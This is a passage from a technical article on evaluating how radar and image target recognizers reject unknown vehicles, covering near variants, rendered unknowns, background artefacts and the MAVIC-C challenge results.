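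| Medium | Same manufacturer, different family | 17 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Hard | Same family, different variant | 13 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The smaller number of hard images explains only a little of the fall from 0.69 to 0.40. Similarity also mattered far more than the number of unknown classes when Vaze and colleagues tested both on a much larger collection of photographs. They graded each unknown class by its total distance from all 1,000 known classes in a tree of categories. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 unknown classes lowered AUROC by about 0.006, while moving from easy to hard unknowns lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06.

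A military tester could grade by role, type and version in the same way, but names are an unreliable guide to appearance. Vaze and colleagues had this problem with cars, because two model years may look identical or completely different. The mismatch could be worse on radar. The BRDM-2 is a wheeled scout car, and grading by name would probably put it closest to the BTR-70, which is also wheeled. Bhanu and Jones's recognizer classified it 32 times as a BTR-70, but also 30 times as a BMP-2, which is tracked.

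Bhanu and Jones measured the similarity between vehicles from the radar data itself. For each pair of echoes on one library vehicle, they counted the matching pairs on the other three. The median count was 110 for the BMP-2, 111 for the T-72, and 91 for the BTR-70. It was zero for the ZSU-23/4, whose echoes cover a larger area. In their table, the recognizer never labeled a test image of another vehicle as a ZSU-23/4. A tester could run the same count between a proposed unknown and each library vehicle, then grade the unknown by its similarity to the closest one.

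### Why near variants pass

Bhanu and Jones's recognizer is old, but its simple vote count makes it easy to see why a changed vehicle gets through. It takes the strongest echoes in an image (39 in one of their settings) and looks up every pair of them in a table built from library vehicles. Each match adds votes for a particular vehicle at a particular angle. If the highest vote total is too low, the recognizer rejects the image.

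An echo from a new fuel drum matches nothing, so it neither adds nor subtracts votes for the T-72. It lowers the score only if it is strong enough to push one of the original echoes out of the top 39. Thirty-nine echoes make 741 pairs. If new equipment displaces five of the original echoes, the remaining 34 still make 561 pairs, which is about three-quarters of the evidence for a T-72 if we ignore the weights the recognizer gives to different pairs.

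Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis in 2022. It holds that many neural-network scores are low for a novel object because features learned in training are missing, not because the network has detected anything new. A near variant keeps most of the familiar features, so its score stays high.

Vaze and colleagues give some evidence that fits the hypothesis. A network turns an image into a vector of features, and training lengthens the vectors of library images that the network classifies confidently. Images classified with less confidence get shorter vectors, and so do many unknowns. Length alone worked well as a familiarity score. Converting the raw class outputs to probabilities discards much of the information about length, and the raw outputs gave a higher AUROC than the probabilities on each of six standard benchmarks, by 0.003 to 0.035. The difficulty of the hard aircraft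 also fits the hypothesis, but it is weak support because almost any reasonable score would do worse on near variants.

Results on random noise don't fit the hypothesis well. Noise contains no wings, wheels or fur, so it should be the easiest unknown to detect. But a network that Vaze and colleagues trained on 100 classes of photographs detected noise less well (AUROC 0.735) than photographs of other objects (0.777), and Inkawhich's plain radar classifier did even worse on noise. Noise may trigger some of the learned features, but then familiarity depends on how a particular network responds, and a tester can't predict it by looking at the object.

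The hypothesis also doesn't apply to every score. A Mahalanobis distance grows when a feature is unusually strong as well as when it is missing, so in principle it can detect an addition to a vehicle. But it is computed only from features that the network extracts. If nothing in training required the network to represent reactive armour, the distance may barely change when the armour is added.

Testers could check the hypothesis on vehicles by training one recognizer on a T-72 without fuel drums and testing it on the same tank with drums, then training another with drums and testing it without. If the hypothesis holds, removing the drums should lower the familiarity score more than adding them. Testers would have to use the same tank throughout, because differences between vehicles could hide the effect.

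Better classifiers may help with near variants. Vaze and colleagues tested a range of network designs on photographs and found that accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.88 for the hard unknowns and 0.63 for the easy ones. One explanation is that a network that separates similar known classes has learned finer details, and a near variant is more likely to lack some of them. But Awais and colleagues found no such pattern with ships, using a library of only two classes.

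Recent methods try to change the features directly. *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network relies on features that several classes share and so places similar unknowns close to known classes. Its training method gives each class its own direction, at right angles to the others. The method also trains on blends of two images with blended labels, which teaches the network to place ambiguous images between the classes. *SpHOR* reports AUROC gains of up to 0.052 on the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

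*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adjusts label smoothing, a technique that trains the network to be slightly less than certain of each label. The method smooths more for images that are already well separated from other classes and less for images close to another class. This improved results by up to 4.7% on the same benchmark. The figures from both papers are best cases and come from photographs, so radar developers would have to repeat the experiments on radar images to know whether the methods would catch a modified tank.

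### The cost of a strict threshold

A user who wants to reject near variants has to set a strict threshold, which will also reject more library vehicles that are muddy, half hidden or seen from an unusual angle. In Inkawhich's work, the scores of library vehicles seen from new angles already overlapped with those of withheld vehicles, and the scores of near variants should overlap with those of library vehicles even more.

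Let *u* be the share of library vehicles that the recognizer meets in unusual conditions. Write *F*₀ for the false rejection rate in ordinary conditions and *F*ᵤ for the rate in unusual ones. The overall false rejection rate is

*F* = (1 − *u*) · *F*₀ + *u* · *F*ᵤ

In the worst case, near variants and library vehicles in unusual conditions have the same distribution of scores. The false rejection rate for those library vehicles, *F*ᵤ, then equals the rejection rate for near variants at every threshold. Suppose a threshold rejects 80% of near variants and 5% of library vehicles in ordinary conditions. If a fifth of library vehicles appear in unusual conditions, the overall false rejection rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80%, or 20%. A test that included library vehicles only in ordinary conditions would have given a rate of 5%.

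More varied training images, the obvious remedy, can make near variants harder to detect. If developers train on T-72s with and without fuel drums under one label, the network learns to ignore the drums. That is useful if the user wants every T-72 named, but not if the user wants to know about versions that differ mainly in external equipment, because the recognizer has been trained to ignore such differences.

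A third answer, such as "T-72 family, version uncertain", may serve some users better. It keeps the type information without claiming more than the image supports. The tester would have to score this answer separately from names and rejections.

### Choosing variants before the test

A tester can avoid most of these problems by settling the list of variants and the expected answers in advance:

1. **Fix the level of the labels.** Write down whether the recognizer must name the broad class, the type or the version.
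2. **List the physical changes.** Dudgeon gives a good starting list: turrets and launchers that move; open hatches, doors and vents; toolboxes, fuel drums, cables and shovels; loaded or empty trucks, with or without a canvas roof; and camouflage netting. Add wartime modifications as they become known.
3. **Remove changes the sensor can't detect.** No algorithm can separate two vehicles that look the same in the sensor's data, so a new engine under an unchanged hull isn't a useful variant for a radar test.
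4. **Write the expected answer beside each remaining change.** The user should do this, and date it, before anyone runs an image.
5. **Add two controls.** One is an unmodified vehicle of the same version that the recognizer has never seen, which measures ordinary variation between vehicles. The other is the library vehicle itself in unusual conditions.
6. **Test changes in combination as well as singly.**
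7. **Report every variant separately, at one threshold.**

For a recognizer that has to name vehicle types, the expected answers for a T-72 might be:

| Change | Expected answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turret turned or hatch open | Name as T-72 | The crew can reverse it in seconds |
| Fuel drums or toolboxes added | Name as T-72 | The vehicle's type and role are the same |
| Reactive armour added | Name as T-72 | Same type, though the user may want to know about the armour |
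| Camouflage net over the hull | Name as T-72 or reject | A refusal is acceptable but a wrong name is not |
| Recovery vehicle on a T-72 hull | Reject | It has a different role and no gun |

Another user could reasonably decide differently about the armour, but the user should decide before anyone sees the results, because a developer who has seen them can move a variant into whichever category gives the better score. Where either answer is acceptable, the tester should leave the variant out of both the rejection rate and the false rejection rate, and count only wrong names as errors.

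The sixth step takes the most work. *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (Higdon, 2001) criticized the common practice of changing one condition at a time because it can't show what happens when several change together. A tank with only fuel drums or only a turned turret might keep a familiarity score above the threshold, while a tank with both falls below it. Three changes, each present or absent, make eight combinations. Changing one at a time covers four of them, the standard vehicle and the three with a single change.

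Higdon recommended testing all combinations where possible and a planned fraction of them where there are too many. A half-fraction of the three-change test needs four combinations, the same number as changing one thing at a time, but it estimates the effect of each change more precisely. It can't separate the effect of one change from the interaction between the other two, so a tester who suspects that the changes interact needs to test all eight combinations. Higdon used simulated performance data and invented effects, so his thesis demonstrates the test design but doesn't measure how strongly such changes interact on real vehicles. The public T-72 images can't show this either, because their only tank with reactive armour also carries fuel drums.

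## Simulated and rendered objects as unknowns

Withheld classes and near variants both require sensor recordings of a real vehicle, which rules out a launcher still in development or one that has appeared only in parade photographs. A tester can instead build a three-dimensional model of the launcher and quickly compute the image that a sensor would record. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, made 21,600 radar images of ten vehicles in about seven minutes on a single graphics card.

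Interpreting the test is harder, since a recognizer may reject a rendered launcher because the image looks rendered. It would then reject a rendered T-72 just as readily.

### From a model to a radar image

Camus and colleagues used Salsa, a ray-tracing simulator from the French company Scalian DS. It makes an image in five steps:

1. Take a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, whose surface is a mesh of flat facets, and place it on a patch of ground.
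2. Assign each facet a material, which determines how strongly it reflects radar waves.
3. Send rays at the model from the radar's position and follow them as they bounce between the facets and the ground. At the last facet, compute the strength and phase of the echo that returns to the radar.
4. Add the echoes together on a grid. In this ideal image, every echo is a sharp point and there is no noise.
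5. Blur the ideal image to the resolution of the real radar and add the radar's noise.

A real SAR combines hundreds or thousands of pulses sent along its flight path. To save time, Salsa traces the rays only once, from the middle of the path, so it misses changes during the flight, such as part of the vehicle passing into shadow.

Rendering also needs enough rays. Camus and colleagues checked this by training recognizers on rendered images alone and testing them on measured MSTAR images. Accuracy was 85% with one ray per square centimetre, and a hundred times as many rays gave no improvement. It fell to 42% with one ray per 1,000 square centimetres.

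A rendered vehicle then needs a background. Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, put rendered vehicles into measured backgrounds. They cut a hole in the background in the shape of the vehicle's radar shadow, filled it with noise and blurred its edge with the radar's response, so the shadow had no artificially sharp outline. Then they added the vehicle's echoes.

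### Where renderings go wrong

*Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) attributes the difference between rendered and measured radar images to inaccurate vehicle models, approximations in the echo calculation and unrealistic backgrounds. Other researchers have found examples of each problem or measured its effect.

Small errors in a vehicle model matter more for radar than for a camera. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared downloaded models with photographs of the actual MSTAR vehicles. The T-62 model had the wrong turret shape and a fuel barrel that was too high. The rear spoilers on the BTR-60 model were too high, which produced echoes that the measured images don't contain. SAMPLE's developers avoided most such errors by adjusting doors, hatches and equipment to match photographs of the same vehicle. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled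 Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, they had to check details down to about 3 cm, the wavelength of the radar, which is impossible for a vehicle that the modelers have never seen up close.

The choice of simulator also affects recognition accuracy. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares Salsa with an older program, MOCEM, using the same vehicle models and materials for both. MOCEM accounts only for the plates and corners that usually dominate a vehicle's echo. Recognizers trained on MOCEM images correctly identified 80.6% of the measured vehicles, compared with 86.4% for Salsa and 87.9% for both together.

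Radar waves also bounce between the vehicle and the ground. *Civilian Vehicle Radar Data Domes*, which describes simulated radar data for vehicles such as a Ford Taurus, includes a ground plane because these double bounces contribute significantly to real echoes. In the Salsa experiments, accuracy was 78% without the double bounces, 79% with a perfectly flat ground, and between 82% and 86% across nine rough surfaces.

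These figures measure how well recognizers name library vehicles, not how well they reject unknowns, but they suggest a problem for tests with rendered unknowns. If the library vehicles stood on rough soil and the launcher is rendered on a flat plate, the recognizer may reject the launcher because of the ground.

### Camera images, scale models and generated images

For an optical image, the renderer computes how light reflects from the vehicle's surfaces. For a thermal image, it also needs their temperatures, so the tester must assume a time of day, the weather and whether the engine has been running. The Air Force Research Laboratory tested the effect of time of day with synthetic optical and infrared data. Classifiers did poorly under lighting absent from their training data, but a few examples from each lighting condition helped considerably.

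Rejection thresholds set on rendered images may not carry over to real ones. In *Open set recognition of aircraft in aerial imagery using synthetic template models*, Bapst, Tran and colleagues trained aircraft recognizers on rendered images. The recognizers could separate real targets from non-targets, but calibrating their scores still required some information from real targets.

Physical scale models avoid the approximations of ray tracing because a real sensor records their echoes. *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2019) describes high-resolution radar images of military target models on a rotating turntable. For a model to reproduce the echoes of the full-size vehicle, the wavelength must shrink by the same factor as the vehicle, so a one-tenth model for a 3 cm radar needs 3 mm waves. The modelmaker must still know the vehicle's shape,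 and the turntable leaves traces in the images.

A generative network can also make unknowns without a model of any particular object. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this for photographs in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained an image generator with two added goals. Its images should look similar to those of the known classes, and already trained classifiers should disagree about which class each image belongs to. They kept only images with moderate disagreement.

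The generated images were harder to detect than a standard set of unknown photographs. Four large networks had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.91 on the standard set and 0.77 to 0.85 on the generated one, and the networks ranked in the same order on both. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that developers may not need a separate collection of unknowns to evaluate detectors.

I would not extend that conclusion to military vehicles.

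The generated photographs show parts of known classes, such as turrets and tracks, in odd arrangements that don't match any vehicle an army fields. The selection step also discards images on which the classifiers agree. This would remove one of the most dangerous kinds of unknown from the test, an unfamiliar vehicle that every network confidently classifies as a T-72.

Generative networks can also make renderings look more like measured images, but Camus and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which this failed for classes absent from the network's training data, as an unseen launcher would be.

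### Rejecting the rendering instead of the vehicle

A tester who compares rendered unknowns with measured library vehicles changes both the vehicle's class and the way the image was made. Researchers who work with photographs call a new class a semantic shift, and they call a change in appearance within the same class a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, since either can occur without the other. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduces a test set of new classes designed to minimize other changes.

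Detectors often respond to a change in appearance (covariate shift) rather than a change in class. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods relied too heavily on covariate shift and could easily reject known classes whose appearance had changed. Rendering causes such a shift, and careful modelling doesn't remove it. When the SAMPLE developers plotted the features of their images, the rendered and measured images of each vehicle formed neighbouring but partly separate groups.

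The control is to test known and unknown vehicles in both measured and rendered form, at one threshold. Here are invented rejection rates for two recognizers:

| Test images | Recognizer A | Recognizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Known vehicles, measured | 5% | 5% |
| Known vehicles, rendered | 60% | 8% |
| Unknown vehicles, measured | 35% | 76% |
| Unknown vehicles, rendered | 80% | 80% |

A test with only measured known vehicles and rendered unknown ones would score recognizers A and B equally, because both would reject 80% of the unknown vehicles and 5% of the known ones. But A also rejects 60% of its library vehicles when they are rendered, while rendering hardly affects B. A rejects only 35% of real unknown vehicles.

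Subtracting the effect of rendering doesn't give a reliable correction. A rejects unknown targets 30 percentage points more often than known ones in measured images but only 20 points more often in rendered images, partly because it already rejects most rendered images. The tester should report all four rates and separate AUROCs for measured and rendered images.

Rendering can also make unknowns harder to detect. Without outlier exposure, Inkawhich's simulated vehicles were harder to reject than withheld ones, though they were easier to reject with it.

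If nobody has measured a launcher, the tester can't determine its rate for measured unknowns. A withheld class with both measured and simulated images can stand in for it, and SAMPLE has ten such classes. However, SAMPLE's vehicle models are unusually accurate. If the launcher's model is partly guesswork, the tester should render the stand-in from an equally rough model.

### Library vehicles that a network treats as outliers

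Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, provide data on known vehicles in both rendered and measured images. They trained 50 networks on rendered SAMPLE images with heavy random noise added, choosing the noise level that gave the best accuracy on measured images. They then examined four of the networks, which covered the range of accuracy.

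Each network turns an image into a vector of 256 numbers. Rainey and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length and measured its distance to the nearest vector from a reference set of noisy rendered images. They called an image an outlier if this distance exceeded a threshold that only 1% of the reference images exceeded. The ranges across the four networks were:

| Images of library vehicles | Outliers | Named correctly |
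|---|---|---|
| Rendered, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Rendered, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, at 14° to 17° elevation | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, at about 30° elevation | 82–96% | 26–81% |

Every vehicle in the table belongs to the library, so a recognizer would be wrong each time it rejected one as an outlier. Although the networks were trained on renderings, they scored clean renderings as less familiar than measured images. They still identified the clean renderings more accurately. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this outlier test is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

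The result also shows a problem with using rendered objects as unknowns. One network treated 92% of the clean renderings of its own library as outliers. If it also rejected 92% of the images of a new launcher rendered the same way, that would not show that it could tell the launcher from a library vehicle.

The networks also treated every photograph of a small object and every image of random noise as an outlier. A tester who used only those images as unknowns would have reported perfect rejection. Rainey and colleagues tested no unfamiliar vehicles, so their experiment does not measure either rate for unknown vehicles.

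### Training on renderings and testing on measurements

Flynn and colleagues compared known and unknown vehicles using only measured images for testing. They trained groups of 25 networks on renderings plus 0 to 250 measured images. The networks in each group differed only in their random starting weights.

| Measured training images | Networks | AUROC | Targets named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
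| 0 | 1 | 0.823 | 43% |
| 0 | 25, averaged | 0.797 | 35% |
| 250 | 1 | 0.912 | 86% |
| 250 | 25, averaged | 0.952 | 92% |

With 25 networks, adding 250 measured images to the training set raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95. The known and unknown test images were all measured, so the networks couldn't separate them by detecting which were rendered. AUROC was low without measured training images because many measured images of known targets looked about as different from the training images as the confusers did.

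Combining networks did not close this gap. Flynn and colleagues blame the poor results without measured images on randomness in the networks' outputs, but averaging usually reduces randomness. More likely, all 25 networks learned the same misleading details from the same renderings. Flynn and colleagues also write that combining networks improved AUROC for every amount of measured data, but AUROC fell from 0.823 to 0.797 in their own summary. Perhaps the single network in that comparison was better than average.

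The experiment doesn't show why the measured images helped so much. They included both mission targets and in-library confusers, averaging about 19 images per class, so the networks could learn what real targets and real non-targets look like on radar. Training one group of networks with measured targets only and another with measured confusers only would separate the two effects.

The gap could be wider in practice, because Flynn and colleagues used SAMPLE's carefully matched renderings. Camus and colleagues note that methods that correctly identified almost 95% of SAMPLE's measured images dropped to 66% in a slightly less favourable setting.

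### A simulated tree and a simulated house

In their 2024 background-insertion work, Camus and colleagues trained target detectors, not classifiers, on rendered vehicles inserted into measured backgrounds. A detector could have scored well by detecting signs of the insertion, so they tested whether the networks had learned to spot inserted objects instead of vehicles.

As a check, they rendered a tree and a country house, with 21 images of each, and inserted them by the same method. A detector that had learned to spot insertions should have marked these too. They scored the results by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms:

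| Inserted objects | Faster-RCNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered vehicles | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| Measured vehicles | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Rendered tree and house | 9.8% | 7.9% |

The low scores on the tree and house are good evidence that the detectors did not simply respond to insertion. The detectors also performed well on patchworks of measured images, in which the vehicles kept their original surroundings, which further supports this conclusion.

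Camus and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the detectors marked less than 10% of the trees and houses. Average precision is the area under a curve of precision against the share of objects found. Precision never exceeds 100%, so the area can't exceed the share found at the loosest threshold. Faster-RCNN's average precision of 9.8% therefore means it marked at least 9.8% of these objects at that threshold, and possibly many more.

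A tree and a house are also easy to tell from a tank. The few false detections were on bright points of the house, which suggests that objects with more metal and more corners would be harder to distinguish. A tester could insert a tractor, a fuel truck and a shipping container in the same way.

### When to render, and how to check the result

Rendering works best when every image in a comparison is rendered. A tester can render a T-72 with and without fuel drums, keeping the ground, angle and noise the same. Errors in the rendering then affect both images and should partly cancel. Rendering all eight combinations of three changes takes little more work than rendering one, whereas measuring them would require refitting a tank and flying the radar again each time. Camus and colleagues plan to vary turrets and fuel tanks in this way to make training data.

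Rendering may also be the only option for a vehicle known just from drawings or a few photographs. The result then applies to a vehicle of the assumed shape, so the tester should render several plausible shapes. It is better to borrow and measure an ordinary lorry or tractor than to render one.

Before relying on a rendered unknown, a tester can check the method on vehicles that have measured images:

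1. Choose several vehicles outside the library and render them using only the kind of information available about the launcher.
2. Match the angles and backgrounds of the measured images.
3. Run both versions of these vehicles, and of the library vehicles, through the recognizer at one threshold.
4. Compare the rendered and measured rejection rates for each vehicle, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average.
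5. Repeat with different ground, materials and vehicle models, and with a second simulator if possible.

For the fifth step, *Synthetic data accuracy sensitivity to CAD model accuracy using ATR-based metrics* (2019) shows how to measure the effect of changing a vehicle model. It compares confusion matrices, which count how often the recognizer assigns each label to each class, before and after the change. A tester could add a column for rejections.

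Measured images are scarce, so developers and testers will compete for them. Camus and colleagues think these images are more useful for adjusting simulations and validating recognizers than for training, although Flynn and colleagues gained a lot by training on just 250. Images used to adjust the renderer can't also validate it. Camus and colleagues report similar accuracy in a single-blind study with different vehicles and a different radar, in which the team that made the renderings never saw the test data. A tester can do the same by fixing the renderer's settings before anyone opens the measured images.

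The check also shows roughly how far to trust the launcher's result. Suppose the rendered and measured rejection rates differ by up to 15 percentage points across six stand-in vehicles. If the recognizer rejects 80% of the rendered launcher images, the rate for the real launcher could plausibly be between 65% and 95%, or outside that range if the launcher model has the wrong shape.

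## Collection artefacts that make unknowns easy to detect

Measured images of real vehicles can mislead a tester in the same way as renderings. Suppose a tester has radar images of ten library vehicles on dry grass in June, then images a borrowed launcher as the unknown on wet ground in November. A recognizer that treats wet ground as unfamiliar will reject every launcher image, and would do so even if the launcher were absent. The wet ground is a collection artefact, a trace of where, when or how someone took an image that reveals whether its object is an unknown.

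Crop size can have the same effect. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the example of an enlarged photograph of an ostrich, a known class. A standard classifier remained 98% confident of its answer, but one familiarity score, which had ranked the original photograph above 99% of the unknown images, ranked the enlarged one above only 62%. This is a single picture, but crops vary in radar work too. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, notes that studies cut MSTAR images to different sizes, leaving different amounts of background around the vehicle. A tester who takes unknowns from a second archive may get different crops as well as different vehicles.

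### How much the background reveals

Researchers have known since 2004 that recognizers can score well on MSTAR by using the ground around the vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated the test with a modern network and added ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. Shaya blacked out either a square around the vehicle or everything outside it, and trained and tested a separate network on each kind of image:

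| Image shown to the network | MSTAR accuracy | ATRNet-STAR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Expected from guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

The background-only MSTAR images contained only a border 16 pixels wide around the square. Some of the 73.3% may come from radar shadows that reach into this border, since Shaya cites an earlier study in which shadows alone identified 77% of the vehicles. The ATRNet-STAR figure may also be inflated, because the standard split assigns images to training and test at random. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical, so the network may have trained on almost the same patch of ground.

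*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces part of the MSTAR effect to the ratio of the vehicle's echo strength to the background's. For a given class, this ratio is similar in the training and test images. Varying the ratio at random made the networks rely less on the background, but large networks still used it.

Training a network on backgrounds shows how much they reveal, but an ordinary recognizer may use less of that information. Shaya cites a 2021 experiment in which Belloni and colleagues tested how much a trained network relied on the background by altering its test images. Removing the background cut accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as masking the vehicle, which cut it to 27%. Part of the drop from removing the background may have occurred because blank surroundings were unfamiliar to the network.

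Shaya measured accuracy at naming library vehicles and did not test rejection, but the results still cast doubt on the withheld-class tests. If each MSTAR class has recognizable ground, a recognizer may reject a withheld class such as the T-62 because its training images did not include that ground. It could also mistake the T-62 for a library tank if the ground beneath them looks similar.

The background can mislead a recognizer when the site changes. Shaya trained a network on ATRNet-STAR's two simplest scenes and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was 22.8% on whole images but 30.8% on the vehicle alone. A recognizer that depends on familiar ground would probably also reject many library vehicles at a new site.

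Pretraining on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, was as accurate as Shaya's first network on whole images from both collections, but 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate on backgrounds alone.

Sensor settings can also become cues. In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on 30 classes seen from elevation angles of 15° and 60°, and on ten classes seen only from 15°. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the 60° test images of those ten classes, compared with 22.4% when no class had 60° training images. It labelled 89.5% of these test images as one of the other 30 classes, apparently because it had learned that a 60° image always shows one of the 30. Unknowns seen from an angle otherwise used only for library vehicles might therefore look more familiar than they should. Shaya concludes that such gaps in the training data do not show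 up as low confidence, but this is untested because the experiment recorded only which names the network gave.

### The 2024 MAVIC-C challenge

The most striking results that an artefact might explain come from a public contest funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge* (Low, Nina and colleagues, 2024) reports on its 2024 classification track, MAVIC-C. The images came from UNICORN, a 2008 collection of radar and optical images from flights over Dayton, Ohio. Teams could train on matched radar and optical images but had to classify the test vehicles from radar images of 55 by 55 pixels.

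The ten known classes were all civilian: sedan, SUV, pickup, van, box truck, motorcycle, flatbed truck, bus, pickup with trailer, and semi truck with trailer. The training set had 364,291 sedans but only 353 semi trucks with trailers. The test set had 200 images of each class. Earlier contests had split the images at random, but in 2024 the organizers took the training, validation and test images from different parts of the city.

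The organizers describe the unknown classes as having fewer examples than the semi truck with trailer. The validation set had 647 unknown images from ten of these classes, including planes, bicycles, dump trucks and people on foot. But all 2,000 unknowns in the test set are listed under one class, "other". This seems to contradict the description, because "other" has 2,077 images in the validation and test sets, while the semi truck with trailer has 630 in all three sets. Perhaps the organizers pooled several rare classes under "other" for the test.

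Each team submitted a class name and a confidence score for every image. The final score was 75% accuracy on the known vehicles and 25% AUROC. Fifty teams entered the test phase, and the top ten were:

| Place | Accuracy | AUROC | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 38.85% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 35.10% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 38.80% | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10.40% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
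| 6 | 10.05% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 10.00% | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 8.45% | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 21.45% | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 18.90% | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Four teams separated known from unknown vehicles almost perfectly but identified the known ones no better than by guessing. The seventh-placed team had an accuracy of exactly 10%, the same as it would have had by calling every vehicle a sedan. The four teams' AUROCs round to 1.00, so they are at least 0.995, and each team ranked at most about 20,000 of the four million possible pairs of one known and one unknown image in the wrong order.

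The scoring formula rewarded this, because an accuracy of 10% with a perfect AUROC scored as high as an accuracy of 27% with an AUROC of 0.5. *PBVS 2024 Solution* (2024) describes the ninth-placed entry, which combined self-supervised learning with translation of radar images into optical ones. That entry identified more than twice as many vehicles correctly as any of the four entries just above it.

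### What could produce a perfect AUROC

Low and colleagues do not comment on the four results. They describe only the top three teams' methods, so any explanation of the results is inference.

An artefact may have separated the "other" images from the rest. The organizers do not state whether the unknowns came from the same part of Dayton as the known test vehicles. Unknowns need no training images, so the organizers could have taken them from anywhere in the collection, and a recognizer might then have identified them by their surroundings. A difference in how the crops were centred, or a block of unknowns at the end of the file list, would have been even easier to exploit.

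The teams may also have used the test images to find the unknowns. They had the unlabelled test set for almost two weeks and could submit up to 12 times, seeing their results after each submission. A team could have sorted the images into groups by appearance, given one group low confidence, and learned from the returned AUROC whether that group held the unknowns. The organizers argue that the submission limit prevented effective tuning on the test set, but finding one large group might take only a few attempts.

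The winning team trained on the test images by clustering them, treating its own confident predictions as labels, and training further on the result. In the previous year's contest, described in *Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge Results* (Low, Nina and colleagues, 2023), the runner-up in the radar track labelled the test images with its own predictions and trained a separate network on the confident and unconfident cases to tell known from unknown. The team also noticed that scenes repeated within the test set, so it grouped images by scene and gave each group its most common label. A recognizer in use has no large batch of its future targets to analyse in this way.

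An artefact or use of the test images seems more likely than a more innocent explanation, because a network that had learned enough about vehicles to separate 2,000 assorted objects from ten known classes should have told a bus from a motorcycle more often than chance. Both could have contributed, since sorting the test images helps only if something separates them. Still, a method can measure how unusual an image is without being able to name anything, and the "other" objects may have looked very different from cars and trucks. The scoring software could also have had a fault.

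The fourth-placed team's result weakly supports this view. The team's AUROC of 0.24 is far below chance, so its scores separated the two groups but in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores would have given an AUROC of 0.76 and lifted the team to second place.

The four perfect scores may not be four independent discoveries of the same flaw, because two of the top teams in the 2023 contest had the same members.

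The 2023 contest had five unknown classes with 3,745 test images, and the best AUROC among the top ten teams in either track was 0.85. Perfect scores appeared only when the test unknowns came from a single listed class, but the region split, the known classes and the teams also changed. The winner's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 37.9% in 2024 under the harder split, which suggests that some of the earlier accuracy had depended on familiar scenes. Low and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance remained high.

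### The 2025 and 2026 editions

In *4th Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge*, Inkawhich, Thorp and colleagues (2025) started from the 2024 design and analysed performance on a sequestered test set, which developers never see. The winning team's paper, *CSRN* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2025), lists the same training counts for every known class as in 2024 and reports results for the top four teams. Their accuracies ranged from 22.6% to 31.8% and their AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.88. None combined a perfect AUROC with chance accuracy, but the four teams that did in 2024 would not have appeared in a top-four table either, so these results do not show that the organizers removed an artefact.

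According to Liu and colleagues, the 2025 contest also measured the true negative rate at a true positive rate of 95%. If known vehicles count as positives, this is the share of unknown targets rejected when 5% of known vehicles are wrongly rejected, which is closer to what a user needs than AUROC. Liu and colleagues do not report their own result on this measure.

Entrants in the 2026 edition again had to submit a class name and a confidence score, with low confidence marking an unknown, according to the announcement by PBVS (2026), the host workshop. The announcement does not name the classes used as unknowns. The organizers' results paper is in CVF's *22nd Workshop on Perception Beyond the Visible Spectrum* (2026).

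### Known objects among the unknowns

An unknown set can also make a recognizer look worse than it is if some of its "unknown" images contain known objects. When the recognizer correctly names such an object, the test counts the answer as an error.

Tests with photographs have commonly included known objects among the unknowns. Most of these tests use the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known ones. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that one popular test set has an "unknown" class of pastry dough, although dough is a known class. It also reports that nearly all the images labelled "aqualung", a class outside the 1,000, show a scuba diver wearing one, and scuba diver is a known class. *In or Out?* (2023) introduced a cleaned set called NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that NINCO's developers inspected every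 image for known objects. With those objects removed, many detectors worked better than earlier tests had suggested.

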